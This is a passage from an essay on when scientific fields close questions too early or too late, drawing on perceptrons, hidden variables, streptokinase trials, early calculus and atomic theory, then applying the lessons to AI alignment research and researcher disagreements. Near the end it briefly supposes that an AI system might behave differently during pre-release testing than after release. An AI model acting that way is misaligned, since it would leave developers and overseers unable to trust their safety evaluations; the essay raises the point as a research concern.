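| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

Adding the two conditions for an output of 1 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the two for an output of 0 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. They can't both be true, so no weights work.

*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) points out that Minsky and Papert went far beyond this example and found similar limits for tasks such as telling whether a figure is connected. The argument about parity also extends to longer inputs. Suppose the perceptron gets *n* bits and can use any number of fixed feature detectors, each of which ignores at least one bit. Flipping a bit that a detector ignores turns an odd input into an even one without changing the detector's response, so each detector contributes the same total to the odd inputs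 as to the even ones. The perceptron's scores for the two groups must therefore have the same sum. But to compute parity, it would need a positive score for every odd input and for no even one, which would make the sums differ. Adding detectors doesn't help unless at least one of them uses all *n* bits.

A second layer with adjustable weights removes the problem. For two bits, one unit can switch on if at least one input is 1, and another if both are. A third unit that switches on when the first is on and the second is off computes parity. So the proof applied to only one kind of network. But nobody in 1969 knew a good way to train several layers, and according to *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023), Minsky and Papert doubted that more layers would help much. Their theorems did not support this guess.

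Later writers have often treated the book as a verdict on the whole field. *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2022) describes the neural network research of the time as "fatally flawed" and blames the result for the loss of nearly a decade of funding. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) says the book ended perceptrons and led researchers to abandon the whole approach. In a 1996 study of the controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued instead that the proofs left much room for interpretation. He argued that the reading of them as the end of neural networks became official because symbolic AI, a rival approach, was becoming established and its supporters needed to justify its position. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, people rewrote the history again.

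It is also unclear how much the book slowed the field. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that Minsky and Papert responded to the charge in the 1988 edition by arguing that work on perceptrons had already slowed considerably before 1969 because researchers had run out of new results. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim resembles what Radomski and colleagues found about ulcers. Someone could test it the same way, by counting papers from the 1960s.

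Some researchers kept working on multilayer networks anyway. Interest returned in the 1980s with backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight in each layer contributed to an error and adjusts it. Someone who left the field in 1969 because nobody could train several layers had a good reason, but it no longer applied once backpropagation made that training possible.

### Hidden variables in quantum mechanics

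Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. A coin toss is also unpredictable in practice, but according to classical physics, someone who knew the exact force, direction and air resistance could work out the result. In the 1920s several physicists wondered whether particles likewise have "hidden variables" that determine each result. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what most physicists took to be a proof that they have no such variables.

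Von Neumann assumed that averages add up. If R and S are two measurable quantities, then

average of (R + S) = average of R + average of S,

even when nobody can measure R and S together. This is true in quantum mechanics. But von Neumann also applied the rule to any smaller group of particles that someone might pick out by their hidden variables. From this and three other assumptions he derived that no group of particles could have a definite result for every measurement, as hidden variables would require.

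John Bell later illustrated the problem with the spin of a particle. In suitable units, measuring spin along either of two perpendicular directions, x and y, gives +1 or −1. Measuring the sum of the two takes a third experiment, with the magnet at another angle, and gives +1.41 or −1.41. If hidden variables fixed all three results for a particle, the first two would add up to −2, 0 or 2, which never matches the third. So no hidden variables could obey von Neumann's rule for single particles.

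The values don't have to add up for each particle, because quantum mechanics predicts only averages over many particles. Suppose it predicts an average of 1 for x, 0 for y and 1 for their sum. A theory could assign x a value of +1 for every particle, y a value of +1 for half of them and −1 for the rest, and the sum a value of +1.41 for about 85 percent of them and −1.41 for the rest. All three averages would be correct, even though the values don't add up for any single particle.

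In 1935, the German philosopher Grete Hermann objected that von Neumann's rule held for particles that quantum mechanics describes in the same way, but that he had no grounds for extending it to subgroups that differed in some undiscovered feature. By extending it, he assumed that no such feature affected the results, which was what he wanted to prove.

Her criticism had little effect at the time. Dieks (2018) explains in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* that she published it in an obscure philosophical series, and that her summary for scientists left out von Neumann and argued that looking for hidden variables was pointless anyway. But the leading physicists Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had read an earlier version in 1933. Von Weizsäcker conceded that the mathematics alone could not exclude hidden variables, though he thought there were strong physical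 reasons against them.

Others treated the proof as final. In a 1943 lecture, the British mathematician Edmund Whittaker cited it and declared that for some phenomena hidden determinism "is definitely disproved". *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate* (Del Santo, 2026) describes the argument that followed, which took place mostly in the journal *Nature*. The physicist Gilbert West complained of being "mathematically bludgeoned" by proofs that could conceal assumptions. The mathematician Henry Piaggio replied that any such proof shows at best that something is impossible "for the problem as formulated".

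Whittaker had also offered a simpler argument about photons, the particles of light. A photon passes through a polarizing filter at angle φ to its own polarization with probability cos²φ. If each photon carried a hidden "yes" or "no", turning the filter while the photons were in flight could not change how many got through, but in fact it does. Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, drafted a reply. Let each photon carry a number λ, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let it pass if λ is at least sin²φ. The fraction that passes is then

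1 − sin²φ = cos²φ,

which is 75 percent at 30 degrees and 25 percent at 60 degrees. Every photon's fate is determined, yet the totals agree with quantum mechanics. Schrödinger did not believe in determinism himself and wanted only to show that nobody had ruled it out. He never published the reply, though Heinrich Pelzer had published a similar model in 1944.

Del Santo nevertheless finds that the search for hidden-variable theories almost disappeared for more than a decade after 1932. It resumed in 1952, when the American physicist David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that reproduced the predictions of quantum mechanics while giving particles definite positions at all times. Louis de Broglie had proposed an early version of Bohm's theory in 1927, five years before the proof, so the general reading of the proof already had an undeveloped counterexample. De Broglie admitted in 1953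 that he had thought the proof more general than it was.

In 1966 Bell published much the same criticism as Hermann's, without knowing of hers. Bell had also asked whether every hidden-variable theory must, like Bohm's, allow an action in one place to instantly affect a particle somewhere else. The resulting theorem, published in 1964, shows that under certain assumptions no theory without such effects can match the predictions of quantum mechanics. Experiments have since agreed with quantum mechanics, but as *Causality, determinism and predictability* (2026) notes, that does not by itself rule out hidden variables. The bacterial hypothesis turned out to be right, whereas nobody has shown that hidden variables exist. The physicists who closed the question may have been right, but they would have missed Bell's theorem if everyone had stopped working on it.

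#### What did von Neumann claim?

By 1988 Bell was calling von Neumann's proof "foolish". Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, replied that Bell had misunderstood it, and Dieks developed this defence. Von Neumann wrote that hidden variables would require changing quantum mechanics "in essential respects", not that they were impossible, and he called it an exaggeration to say that causality was finished. On this reading, the rule about averages defines what "R + S" means when nobody can measure R and S together, and a hidden-variable theory has to give up the way quantum mechanics represents physical quantities, which is by mathematical objects called operators. Bohm's theory does give this up, since measuring a particle's momentum generally doesn't reveal a momentum it already had.

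Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, answer that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines the sum, so the rule about averages is a real assumption. A theory can drop this rule for the hidden subgroups without damaging quantum mechanics, a possibility von Neumann never considered. Acuña (2021), in *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited*, sides with Bub and Dieks. Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, suspect that the English translation caused some of the trouble, because one passage translates the German word for "test" as "prove". They concede that this can't explain Hermann's criticism, since she probably read the original.

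Much of this depends on what von Neumann meant when he wrote that if hidden variables existed, quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false". If he meant its predictions, he was wrong, because Bohm's theory has hidden variables and makes the same predictions. If he meant its mathematical framework, he was right. The surrounding text favours the second reading, but Whittaker and de Broglie mistook his narrow result for a general one, whether or not von Neumann did.

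### Does the pattern hold?

In all three cases, some people took a narrow result for a general one, but it is much harder to show that this mistake closed the question. The ulcer case is the weakest example, because the researchers seem to have left the question before Palmer's result appeared. The perceptron theorem differs most from its reputation, but the field may already have been slowing down. The evidence is strongest for von Neumann's proof, since de Broglie admitted to misreading it, but Bohr's circle had other reasons to reject hidden variables.

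The clearer similarity between the cases is that the abandoned idea no longer gave people anything productive to do. Bacteriologists had no bacterium whose effects others could reproduce, perceptron researchers had no way to train several layers, and a hidden-variable theory that matched quantum mechanics exactly would have predicted nothing new. Kuhn's electricians also stopped arguing because they had found better work. People may then use a negative result mainly to justify a decision they have already made for other reasons.

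This is a reason to write down why a question is being closed. In each case somebody knew about the gap early on. Freedberg and Barron had warned about the stain, Hermann had identified the unsupported assumption, and it was clear from the start that the theorems about perceptrons covered only one kind of network. If each field had kept these points on record, it could have turned them into conditions for reopening the question, such as a silver stain that shows bacteria in most ulcer patients, a method for training several layers, or a working hidden-variable theory. Something close to each of these did reopen the question. But writing down the conditions would not have ensured that anyone checked whether they were met, for example by using the silver stain.

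Alignment researchers could keep the same kind of record. For example, a team that finds no mesa-optimizers in a hundred small networks should note how small the networks were, because the result would be a poor reason to stop examining larger ones.

### Hindsight and selection

These cases are famous because scientists later reopened the questions, so they are not a random sample. People who favoured the abandoned ideas also helped to publicize the cases. Warren and Marshall told the story about Palmer. Dieks argues that the story of von Neumann's foolish mistake was useful to Bell, who openly campaigned against the dominant interpretation of quantum mechanics. Writers still use the von Neumann case to support their own arguments. *Provability of Consistency* (2026), for example, presents it as a precedent for its attack on a standard view in mathematical logic.

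Correct closures seldom get this attention. By 1940, doctors had rightly rejected Rosenow's theory that infected teeth and tonsils caused ulcers. Their decision saved patients from pointless and dangerous operations, but philosophers do not use it as a standard example.

Histories of science can make premature closure look much more common than it is. Suppose a science closes 100 questions, 90 of them correctly and 10 too early. Researchers later reopen five of the ten. Historians write about four of those five and two of the 90 correct closures. Someone who reads all six histories will find that two thirds of the closures in them were mistakes, when the true figure is 10 percent.

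The same problem affects the warning sign. Suppose a narrow result taken for a general one played a part in eight of the ten premature closures and 45 of the 90 correct ones. Then 8 of the 53 closures with the warning sign were premature, or about 15 percent. Finding the sign would raise the chance of a mistake from 10 percent to 15, which might justify a second look but not much more. Nobody knows the real numbers, because nobody has counted how often the sign occurs in closures that turned out well.

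Radomski and colleagues think that fields rarely close questions too early. The most prominent examples they name are Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial cause of ulcers, and they argue that a community about to reject a good theory usually splits into camps instead. That may be right, but a count of known cases leaves out every good idea that a field dropped and never picked up again. So although any one famous case makes early closure look more common than it is, the true rate could be higher than the known cases suggest.

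Hindsight also affects how we judge the people involved. Anyone who knows that bacteria cause ulcers will see Palmer's choice of stain as an obvious blunder and the early bacteriologists' failed experiments as bad luck. A doctor in 1950 knew only that several bacterial theories had failed and that an operation to reduce acid worked. Whether that doctor was right to stop looking for a bacterial cause depends on what a further test would have required and what it could have changed, given what people knew then.

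Historians could get better evidence by choosing cases before looking at how they turned out. They could take the questions that medical reviews listed as open in 1930, find the ones researchers had stopped working on by 1950, and check how many of those closures still look right. They could do much of the counting with the method Radomski and colleagues used on ulcers. Until somebody does this, the three cases can show that capable scientists sometimes stop working on a question too early and don't return to it for decades, but not how often this happens.

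## Historical cases of late closure and of building without closure

Late closure is harder to notice than early closure, because people go on doing respectable work on a question that no longer needs it. Medicine is an exception because doctors publish trials with dates and patient counts, which let statisticians work out afterward when the answer became available. Mathematicians and chemists have built without closure, working for a century or more from ideas whose foundations were openly in dispute, and most of what they built has lasted.

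### Streptokinase for heart attacks

Most heart attacks happen when a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart muscle. Between 1959 and 1988, researchers ran 33 trials of intravenous streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots. Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992) reviewed these trials in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*. A cumulative meta-analysis pools trials into one estimate and recalculates it each time another trial comes out, which shows what somebody could have known at each date.

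By 1973, eight trials had tested streptokinase in 2,432 patients. Their pooled odds ratio for death was 0.74 (95 percent confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92), so if 13 of every 100 patients die without the drug, about 10 die with it. Researchers then ran 25 more trials with 34,542 patients, which narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate. Two large trials, GISSI in 1986 and ISIS-2 in 1988, account for nearly 29,000 of those patients. If half of the later patients did not get streptokinase, and it would have saved three in every hundred of them, giving it to them would have prevented about 500 deaths.

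That assumes the answer was available in 1973. Lau and colleagues used the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, but applying that threshold again after each trial raises the chance of a false positive. If a drug does nothing and somebody tests the pooled data after each of ten equal batches of patients, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 percent. Sequential testing controls this risk by requiring stronger evidence early on.

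Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, redid the analysis in this way. They first asked how many patients a conclusive answer would take if 19 percent died without the drug and 15.2 percent with it. A single trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference needs about

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.171 × 0.829 / 0.038² ≈ 4,100 patients.

Here 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold, 1.28 comes from the 90 percent chance of detection, 0.171 is the average death rate (and 0.829 the survival rate), and 0.038 is the difference between the two death rates. The results of the streptokinase trials varied more than chance would explain. To allow for this, Boesen and Gluud divided the formula's result by 0.48, which raised the requirement to 8,597 patients. Very strong results could still end the inquiry before that number was reached, and they did in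 1985, with a trial called ISAM. In 1997 Pogue and Yusuf had made more cautious assumptions, which required 15,560 patients. The date of closure therefore depends heavily on the stopping rule.

| Rule for closing the question | When the streptokinase trials met it |
| --- | --- |
| Pooled result significant at 5 percent | 1973, after 8 trials |
| Pooled result significant at 0.1 percent | 1977, after 15 trials |
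| Boesen and Gluud's sequential boundary | 1985, with ISAM |
| Pogue and Yusuf's sequential boundary | During GISSI, which came out in 1986 |

GISSI and ISIS-2 had both started by the time ISAM came out. Boesen and Gluud also doubt that the earlier trials should have been pooled. Some compared streptokinase with a placebo, and others with heparin (another drug that acts on clotting), glucose or nothing. Some counted deaths after three weeks and others after six months. ISAM was the only large, blinded, placebo-controlled trial before GISSI and ISIS-2, so Boesen and Gluud consider both later trials justified. Pooling would be even more of a problem for studies of mesa-optimizers, since the researchers might not even have been looking for the same thing.

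*Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995), which gives the date for the 0.1 percent threshold, compares streptokinase with magnesium. Seven small trials of magnesium for heart attacks had met the same threshold by 1990, and in 1993 researchers argued that doctors should start using it without further delay. Then a very large trial, ISIS-4, found no benefit. Closing the question at 5 percent would have saved lives with streptokinase, but even the much stricter 0.1 percent threshold would have made magnesium a standard treatment although it was ineffective.

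GISSI and ISIS-2 may have been useful even to people who already believed in streptokinase, because the trials could still change what other doctors did. The ISIS-2 investigators wrote in 1985 that no plausible bias could account for the drug's benefit, but they still went ahead with their trial. Many doctors at the time distrusted pooled results and didn't widely recommend such drugs until after the large trials.

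Research on other treatments shows the same mixture of waste and caution. *Accumulating Research* (Clarke, Brice and Chalmers, 2014) collected 50 reports containing more than 1,500 cumulative meta-analyses. By June 1992, twelve trials with about 2,500 patients had shown that aprotinin greatly reduces the need for blood transfusions in heart surgery. Ten years later the total had passed 8,000 patients and the conclusion had not changed. Researchers studying steroids for brain injuries ran 16 trials over 23 years, all too small to show whether the drugs helped or harmed. One very large trial then found that they increased deaths. More small trials would not have settled that question, and more rounds of the same argument may not settle a conceptual one.

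Clarke and colleagues looked for examples and did not try to measure how often such waste occurs. They cite a study of 65 meta-analyses in which half needed no more than four trials to come within 10 percent of the final estimate. However, it was hard to tell beforehand which estimates would still change. The collection had fewer cases in which a discouraging early result later turned positive. Clarke and colleagues suggest that discouraging results may deter further trials, which would hide any good treatment that a field had dropped too soon.

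### Trials that stopped early

One remedy for late closure is to end a trial as soon as the treatment seems to work. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped for this reason with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that had not. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the others. At that ratio, a treatment that prevented 20 percent of bad outcomes in the other trials would typically seem to prevent 43 percent in a stopped trial, and a treatment that did nothing would seem to prevent 29 percent. The exaggeration was largest in trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other events. After adjusting for the number of events, Bassler and colleagues found that using a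 formal stopping rule made no difference to the size of the exaggeration.

Several statisticians objected to the comparison. In a letter under the heading *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010) pointed out that trials are most likely to stop early when chance inflates their results. Suppose ten trials test a treatment that prevents a fifth of deaths. By chance, two show a 40 percent reduction and stop early, while the other eight show an average reduction of 15 percent. The relative risks are 0.60 and 0.85, and their ratio is 0.71, even though the ten trials average to the true 20 percent reduction. In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori noted that the stopped trials still overstated the benefit when the comparison group included them, with a ratio of 0.85. They also suspected that an apparent success discourages people from running the later trials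 that would correct it.

Both sides accept that a trial stopped early, read on its own, tends to overstate a treatment's benefit. But this bias isn't always a reason to continue the trial. In another of the letters, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming argue that if one treatment clearly saves more lives, giving patients the other one just to measure the difference more precisely raises serious ethical objections. A research team that stops after a run of good results may likewise have chosen the right agenda, but it should expect the agenda's advantage to be smaller than the results suggest.

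### Calculus before rigour

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus in the late seventeenth century. One of its basic operations is finding a derivative, the rate at which a quantity is changing. To find the derivative of x², let x grow by a small amount h and divide the growth of x² by h:

((x + h)² − x²)/h = (2xh + h²)/h = 2x + h.

Letting h vanish then leaves 2x, so a ball that has rolled x² metres after x seconds is moving at 2x metres per second.

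This answer is correct, but the reasoning behind it is invalid. The philosopher George Berkeley objected in *The Analyst* (1734) that h must be nonzero when we divide by it and zero when we drop it. We can't keep a result that depends on the first assumption after replacing that assumption with its opposite. In ordinary logic, contradictory assumptions can prove anything. For example, if h is zero, then 1 × h = 2 × h, and if h is also not zero, we can divide both sides by h and conclude that 1 = 2.

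Berkeley wrote that he had "no Controversy about your Conclusions, but only about your Logic and Method", and he explained how bad reasoning could produce a true answer. Take the curve y² = x at the point where x and y are both 1. If x grows by 0.21, y grows by 0.1, but the tangent at that point rises by 0.105. Mathematicians who treated a tiny piece of the curve as straight used the curve's rise in place of the tangent's, which made their result 0.005 too low. But they calculated the curve's rise with a rule that left out the square of the growth in y, which gave 0.105 instead of 0.1 and so made the result 0.005 too high. The two errors cancel exactly for a step of any size.

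Leibniz also had doubts about infinitely small quantities, but he used them anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Continuity and Infinitesimals*, he regarded them as useful fictions that shorten arguments, although followers such as Johann Bernoulli believed they existed. Berkeley worried that the followers could easily "confound the usefulness of a Rule with the certainty of a Truth", especially if they were more used to computing than to thinking.

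The repair came in the 1820s from the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy, and it avoids ever setting h to zero. The derivative of x² is 2x because we can keep the ratio as close to 2x as anyone demands by keeping h small enough. In modern notation, L is the derivative if for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

|(f(x + h) − f(x))/h − L| < ε whenever 0 < |h| < δ.

For x², the ratio is 2x + h, which differs from 2x by exactly h, so δ = ε works. For example, the ratio is within 0.001 of 2x for any nonzero h smaller than 0.001 in size.

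Mathematicians probably couldn't have found this repair in 1734 by arguing harder. In 1784 the Berlin Academy offered a prize for a satisfactory foundation for calculus, and no entry satisfied Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who had helped set the problem. Meanwhile, mathematicians used calculus to solve the equations for vibrating strings and for the motion of the solar system, and some of their techniques later became the means of repairing the foundations. Grabiner (1983), in *Who Gave You the Epsilon?*, traces Cauchy's methods to eighteenth-century work on approximations. Jean d'Alembert, for example, calculated how large an error could remain after adding a given number of terms of an infinite series. Cauchy instead started with a permitted error (the letter ε probably stands for *erreur*) and asked how many terms would achieve it. Winer similarly says that ARC's technical problems have clarified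 its concepts.

Few results failed in the meantime. Grabiner's explanation is that eighteenth-century mathematicians mostly worked with well-behaved functions, many of them from physics, and that the best mathematicians had a good sense of which methods to trust. The failures were mainly general claims about all functions. Lagrange tried to base calculus on the belief that any function equals a power series (a sum of multiples of 1, x, x² and so on), except perhaps at isolated points. But the function that is 0 at x = 0 and e^(−1/x²) everywhere else has derivatives that are all 0 at x = 0. Its power series there is therefore 0 for all x, while the function itself is about 0.37 at x = 1.

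Cauchy made a similar mistake in the very book that introduced the new rigour. He stated in 1821 that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a finite total at every point, the total is continuous too. Five years later the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel pointed to the series

sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …

As x approaches π from below, the total approaches π/2, about 1.57. At π every term is zero, so the total drops to zero. Historians still argue about whether Cauchy had a stricter kind of convergence in mind. Grabiner finds that Cauchy did not distinguish convergence at each point from convergence at the same rate everywhere, and that nobody in the 1820s could easily have seen how much the difference mattered.

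### Atoms as a useful ladder

In 1808 the English chemist John Dalton proposed that each element consists of atoms with a characteristic weight, and that these atoms combine in small whole numbers. This explained why 12 grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen to make one gas and with exactly twice as much to make another. But nobody could observe an atom, and many chemists were reluctant to say that atoms existed.

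Whitt (1990) argues in *Theory Pursuit* that scientists typically pursue a theory without accepting or rejecting it, and that many chemists treated Dalton's atomic theory this way for most of the nineteenth century. One of them, Edward Frankland, could not accept the theory as true and did not want to be a "blind believer" in atoms, but he planned to keep using it "as a useful ladder".

Frankland's caution was reasonable, because weighing substances could not show what their atoms were like. Water contains 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. Dalton assumed that it had one atom of each, which makes an oxygen atom 8 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. If water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, an oxygen atom is 16 times as heavy. Both assumptions fit the measurements equally well. Chemists used different atomic weights for decades, and in 1861 August Kekulé listed 19 formulas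 that people had proposed for acetic acid, the acid in vinegar.

Atoms still helped chemists predict things they could check. In 1874 the Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff proposed that a carbon atom's four bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron. If they pointed to the corners of a flat square, there would be two versions of dichloromethane, which has two hydrogen and two chlorine atoms around one carbon. The chlorines could be next to each other or opposite. On a tetrahedron all the corners are next to each other, so there can be only one version, and chemists have found only one.

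Van 't Hoff was less impressed by the kinetic-molecular theory, which explains heat and gas pressure by the motion of molecules. Whitt reports that in the 1880s he judged the theory by its results and compared it to an investment that barely earned the 4 percent interest then available on money. Judging a theory by its results is the right kind of test for deciding what to work on. But the theory later helped end the dispute over atoms, and a field that dropped every theory with poor recent results would have lost this one.

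From 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin counted tiny grains of resin suspended in water. The grains thin out with height, as air does, and kinetic theory relates the rate of thinning to the number of molecules in a mole. Perrin then collected estimates of this number from different phenomena, including the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. They ranged from about 6 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³. If atoms were only a convenient fiction, there would be little reason for such different methods to agree. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the best-known opponents of atomic theory, announced that he had changed his mind.

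### What made it safe to build?

Mathematicians and chemists could often check a result without settling the dispute about its foundations. Leonhard Euler provides a good example, in a calculation that Grabiner describes. Euler wanted the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, and knew a rule about polynomials whose constant term is 1. If we add up the reciprocals of the values at which such a polynomial is zero, we get the coefficient of the variable with its sign changed. Euler applied the rule to the infinite series

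1 − u/6 + u²/120 − …,

which is zero when u is π², 4π², 9π² and so on. This gave

1/6 = 1/π² + 1/(4π²) + 1/(9π²) + …,

and multiplying by π² gave a total of π²/6 for the original sum.

The rule does not hold for infinite series in general. Multiplying Euler's series by eᵘ, which is never zero, gives a new series that also starts with 1 and is zero at the same values of u, but its coefficient of u is 5/6. The rule would give −5/6 for a sum of positive numbers. But anyone who distrusted the argument could add up the terms. The first hundred come to about 1.6350, and simple bounds show that the rest add between 1/101 and 1/100. The total therefore lies between 1.6448 and 1.6450, which is consistent with π²/6, about 1.6449.

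Chemists had similar checks. A chemist who rejected atoms could still weigh the ingredients or try to make a compound that an atomist had predicted. Such checks protected people who relied on the results, but often provided little evidence about the foundations. For example, repeatedly weighing water would not have shown how many hydrogen atoms a water molecule contains.

It might also have helped that errors stayed local, though this fits calculus better than chemistry. The contradiction about h could have spread everywhere, as the proof that 1 = 2 shows. Mathematicians avoided this by dividing first and letting h vanish only afterwards. *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy* (Brown and Priest, 2004) offers a logical model of such reasoning. The model separates the contradictory assumptions into chunks that are each consistent, and lets only certain conclusions pass from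 one to the next. In the example, h is not zero in the first chunk, and only the formula 2x + h passes to the second, where h is zero. According to an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics*, anyone who believes the conclusion ought to believe all the premises equally, so the method may explain how people discovered a result but not justify it. That is a fair objection to the proof, but it doesn't affect the explanation of why the contradiction did so little damage.

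In chemistry, a wrong atomic weight for oxygen led to wrong formulas for water, acetic acid and many other compounds. The error spread throughout the field and caused decades of confusion. Chemistry still flourished, so a field can evidently build successfully without keeping its errors local.

The chemists could recover because they could replace the foundation and keep the results built on it. When they changed oxygen's atomic weight from 8 to 16, they rewrote HO as H₂O, but water still contained 8 grams of oxygen per gram of hydrogen. Their measurements would have remained valid even if Perrin had shown that atoms did not exist. Mathematicians could also change foundations. *The Origins of Cauchy's Rigorous Calculus* (Grabiner, 1981) explains that a rigorous foundation had to yield all the existing valid results. Cauchy's foundation yielded most of them, and later mathematicians filled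 its gaps. In the twentieth century, Abraham Robinson found a consistent way to bring infinitesimals back, and results such as the derivative of x² stayed the same through all these changes.

In both fields, researchers could also usually check a result before much depended on it. A wrong calculation or a failed synthesis usually wasted little time or material. By contrast, the surgeons who removed teeth and tonsils to treat ulcers could not undo their operations. Calculus and atomic chemistry are famous for having succeeded, so they can't show how often fields that build this way succeed.

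### Which of these conditions does alignment research meet?

Alignment researchers have good checks for some claims about existing systems. When ARC estimates a network's average output from its weights, anybody can run the network on many inputs and compare, much as one can check Euler's result by adding up terms of his series. The check works whether or not one accepts ARC's views on explanation.

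The checks are much weaker for claims about how a system will behave in situations nobody has tested. A mathematician who has added a hundred terms of Euler's series can prove that the remaining terms add no more than 1/100, but a researcher who has run ten thousand tests on an AI system usually has no comparable limit on what it might do in the next one. Claims about systems more capable than any that exist can't be tested directly.

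Some errors in alignment research are local. If a team builds a tool for finding internal search and networks turn out not to search, the team has wasted its work, but another team's method for monitoring an AI system's actions may be unaffected. A mistaken answer to a foundational question is unlikely to stay local, though, and Christiano expects that most existing alignment methods will tend to fail together.

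Chemistry suggests that a field can cope with shared errors if its results do not depend on the disputed idea, and alignment researchers can partly control whether theirs do. In the earlier example of 40 networks, two researchers disagreed about whether 25 of them had goals or only 15. If they publish only these totals, the results lose much of their value when the definition of a goal changes. Readers could recalculate the total under either definition if the researchers also published how many networks pursued something consistently and how many of those seemed to run a search, just as chemists could rewrite HO as H₂O. Similarly, researchers studying value learning can record what people chose and under what conditions, along with the values inferred from those choices.

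A safety argument is harder to rescue in this way. Suppose a developer argues that a system is safe to release because it contains no mesa-optimizer. If researchers later find that dangerous behaviour doesn't require internal search, the developer can't translate the conclusion into the new terms and would need a new argument. By then, the developer might already have released the system.

Alignment researchers may also have less time. Cauchy's book came out 87 years after Berkeley's, and Perrin began his measurements a century after Dalton published his theory. In the meantime, nobody had to decide whether to do something irreversible based only on infinitesimals or atoms. An engineer who distrusted calculus could test a beam before putting it in a bridge. AI developers can also test a system before release, but unlike a beam, the system might behave differently during the test, which would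 make the results less informative.

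## Records and surveys of disagreement among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers hope to settle their disputes faster than the mathematicians and chemists did, and the easiest thing to try is arguing with each other. Records of such arguments suggest that established opponents seldom come to agree, though the arguments often clarify what they disagree about.

### Soares's two hundred hours

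When Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) entered the field around 2013, MIRI already disagreed with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky already disagreed with Christiano. Soares hoped that enough discussion would resolve these disputes. In 2023 he estimated, with low confidence, how much time he had spent trying to reach agreement with people whose views were far from MIRI's.

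| Person | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Paul Christiano | 100 (perhaps 50 to 200) |
| Daniel Dewey | 40 (possibly over 100) |
| Nick Beckstead | 30 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 20 |
| Tom Davidson | 15 |

Soares and Christiano converged very little. Soares had tried unstructured argument, facilitated discussion, slow written exchanges and live written debate, and none noticeably sped up convergence. Christiano had also worked with MIRI's researchers and tried hard to understand them. Soares reasoned that if the two of them could not get much closer in all that time, an hour with somebody who knew MIRI's views less well would achieve even less. He advised researchers to pursue whatever work they think is fruitful without first resolving their disagreements with others, as long as the work isn't "burning the commons".

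He did not advise them to stop arguing altogether. Writing down a view helps to refine it and attracts people who want to work on it, and occasionally arguing with an opponent exposes weak points. People regularly told Soares that he had convinced them of something, but they had rarely started out as far from his views as Christiano. An argument written for one opponent may persuade other readers even if it doesn't persuade that opponent.

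Karnofsky wrote up a later discussion in which he and Soares disagreed about whether an AI system trained to imitate an alignment researcher could do useful research without becoming dangerous. One reader said this was the first time anyone had questioned Soares concretely enough to show where his confidence came from, but added that understanding Soares's story was no reason to trust it. Another reader, himself an alignment researcher, traced part of his own disagreement with Soares to which step in research is slowest. Soares thought it was noticing that a model is wrong and letting go of it, while the reader thought it was finding the parts of a model that are right.

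Soares's account of his hours of debate is weak evidence about debate in general. It is one participant's recollection, and he spent those hours on the people he found hardest to convince. He also thought established researchers already agreed about most things that anyone could easily test, so the long conversations were about the remaining questions. Small shifts in belief would be easy to miss without a record of what each person believed at the start, and Soares thought such shifts might add up over the years.

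One commenter concluded more harshly that engineers had good reason not to engage with the field, and that there was evidence of something wrong with its reasoning. From a distance, the commenter argued, an engineer sees lasting disagreements about basic matters and theories that make few distinctive predictions, and the field will carry on however well anyone criticizes one part of it. Others replied that opponents in every science fail to convince each other, and that MIRI would happily close if somebody refuted its central worry. The first commenter still thought alignment was worse off than most sciences, because its researchers don't agree on what good work looks like, and expected them to discard over 80 percent of what they had written.

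Suppose a field stays divided over a claim, with half its researchers giving it a 90 percent probability and the other half giving it 10 percent. One half must be badly wrong, and an outsider who can't judge the arguments has no reason to trust either half on that claim. The outsider might still learn from whatever both halves accept. Researchers who have studied the arguments themselves don't have to move to 50 percent just because an outsider would.

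### The debates of 2021

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of very lightly edited debates held on the chat service Discord. The first was between Yudkowsky and Ngo, with Soares moderating. Yudkowsky opened by saying he hoped, perhaps not quite seriously, that they could settle that day how hard alignment is. Later participants included Christiano and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind.

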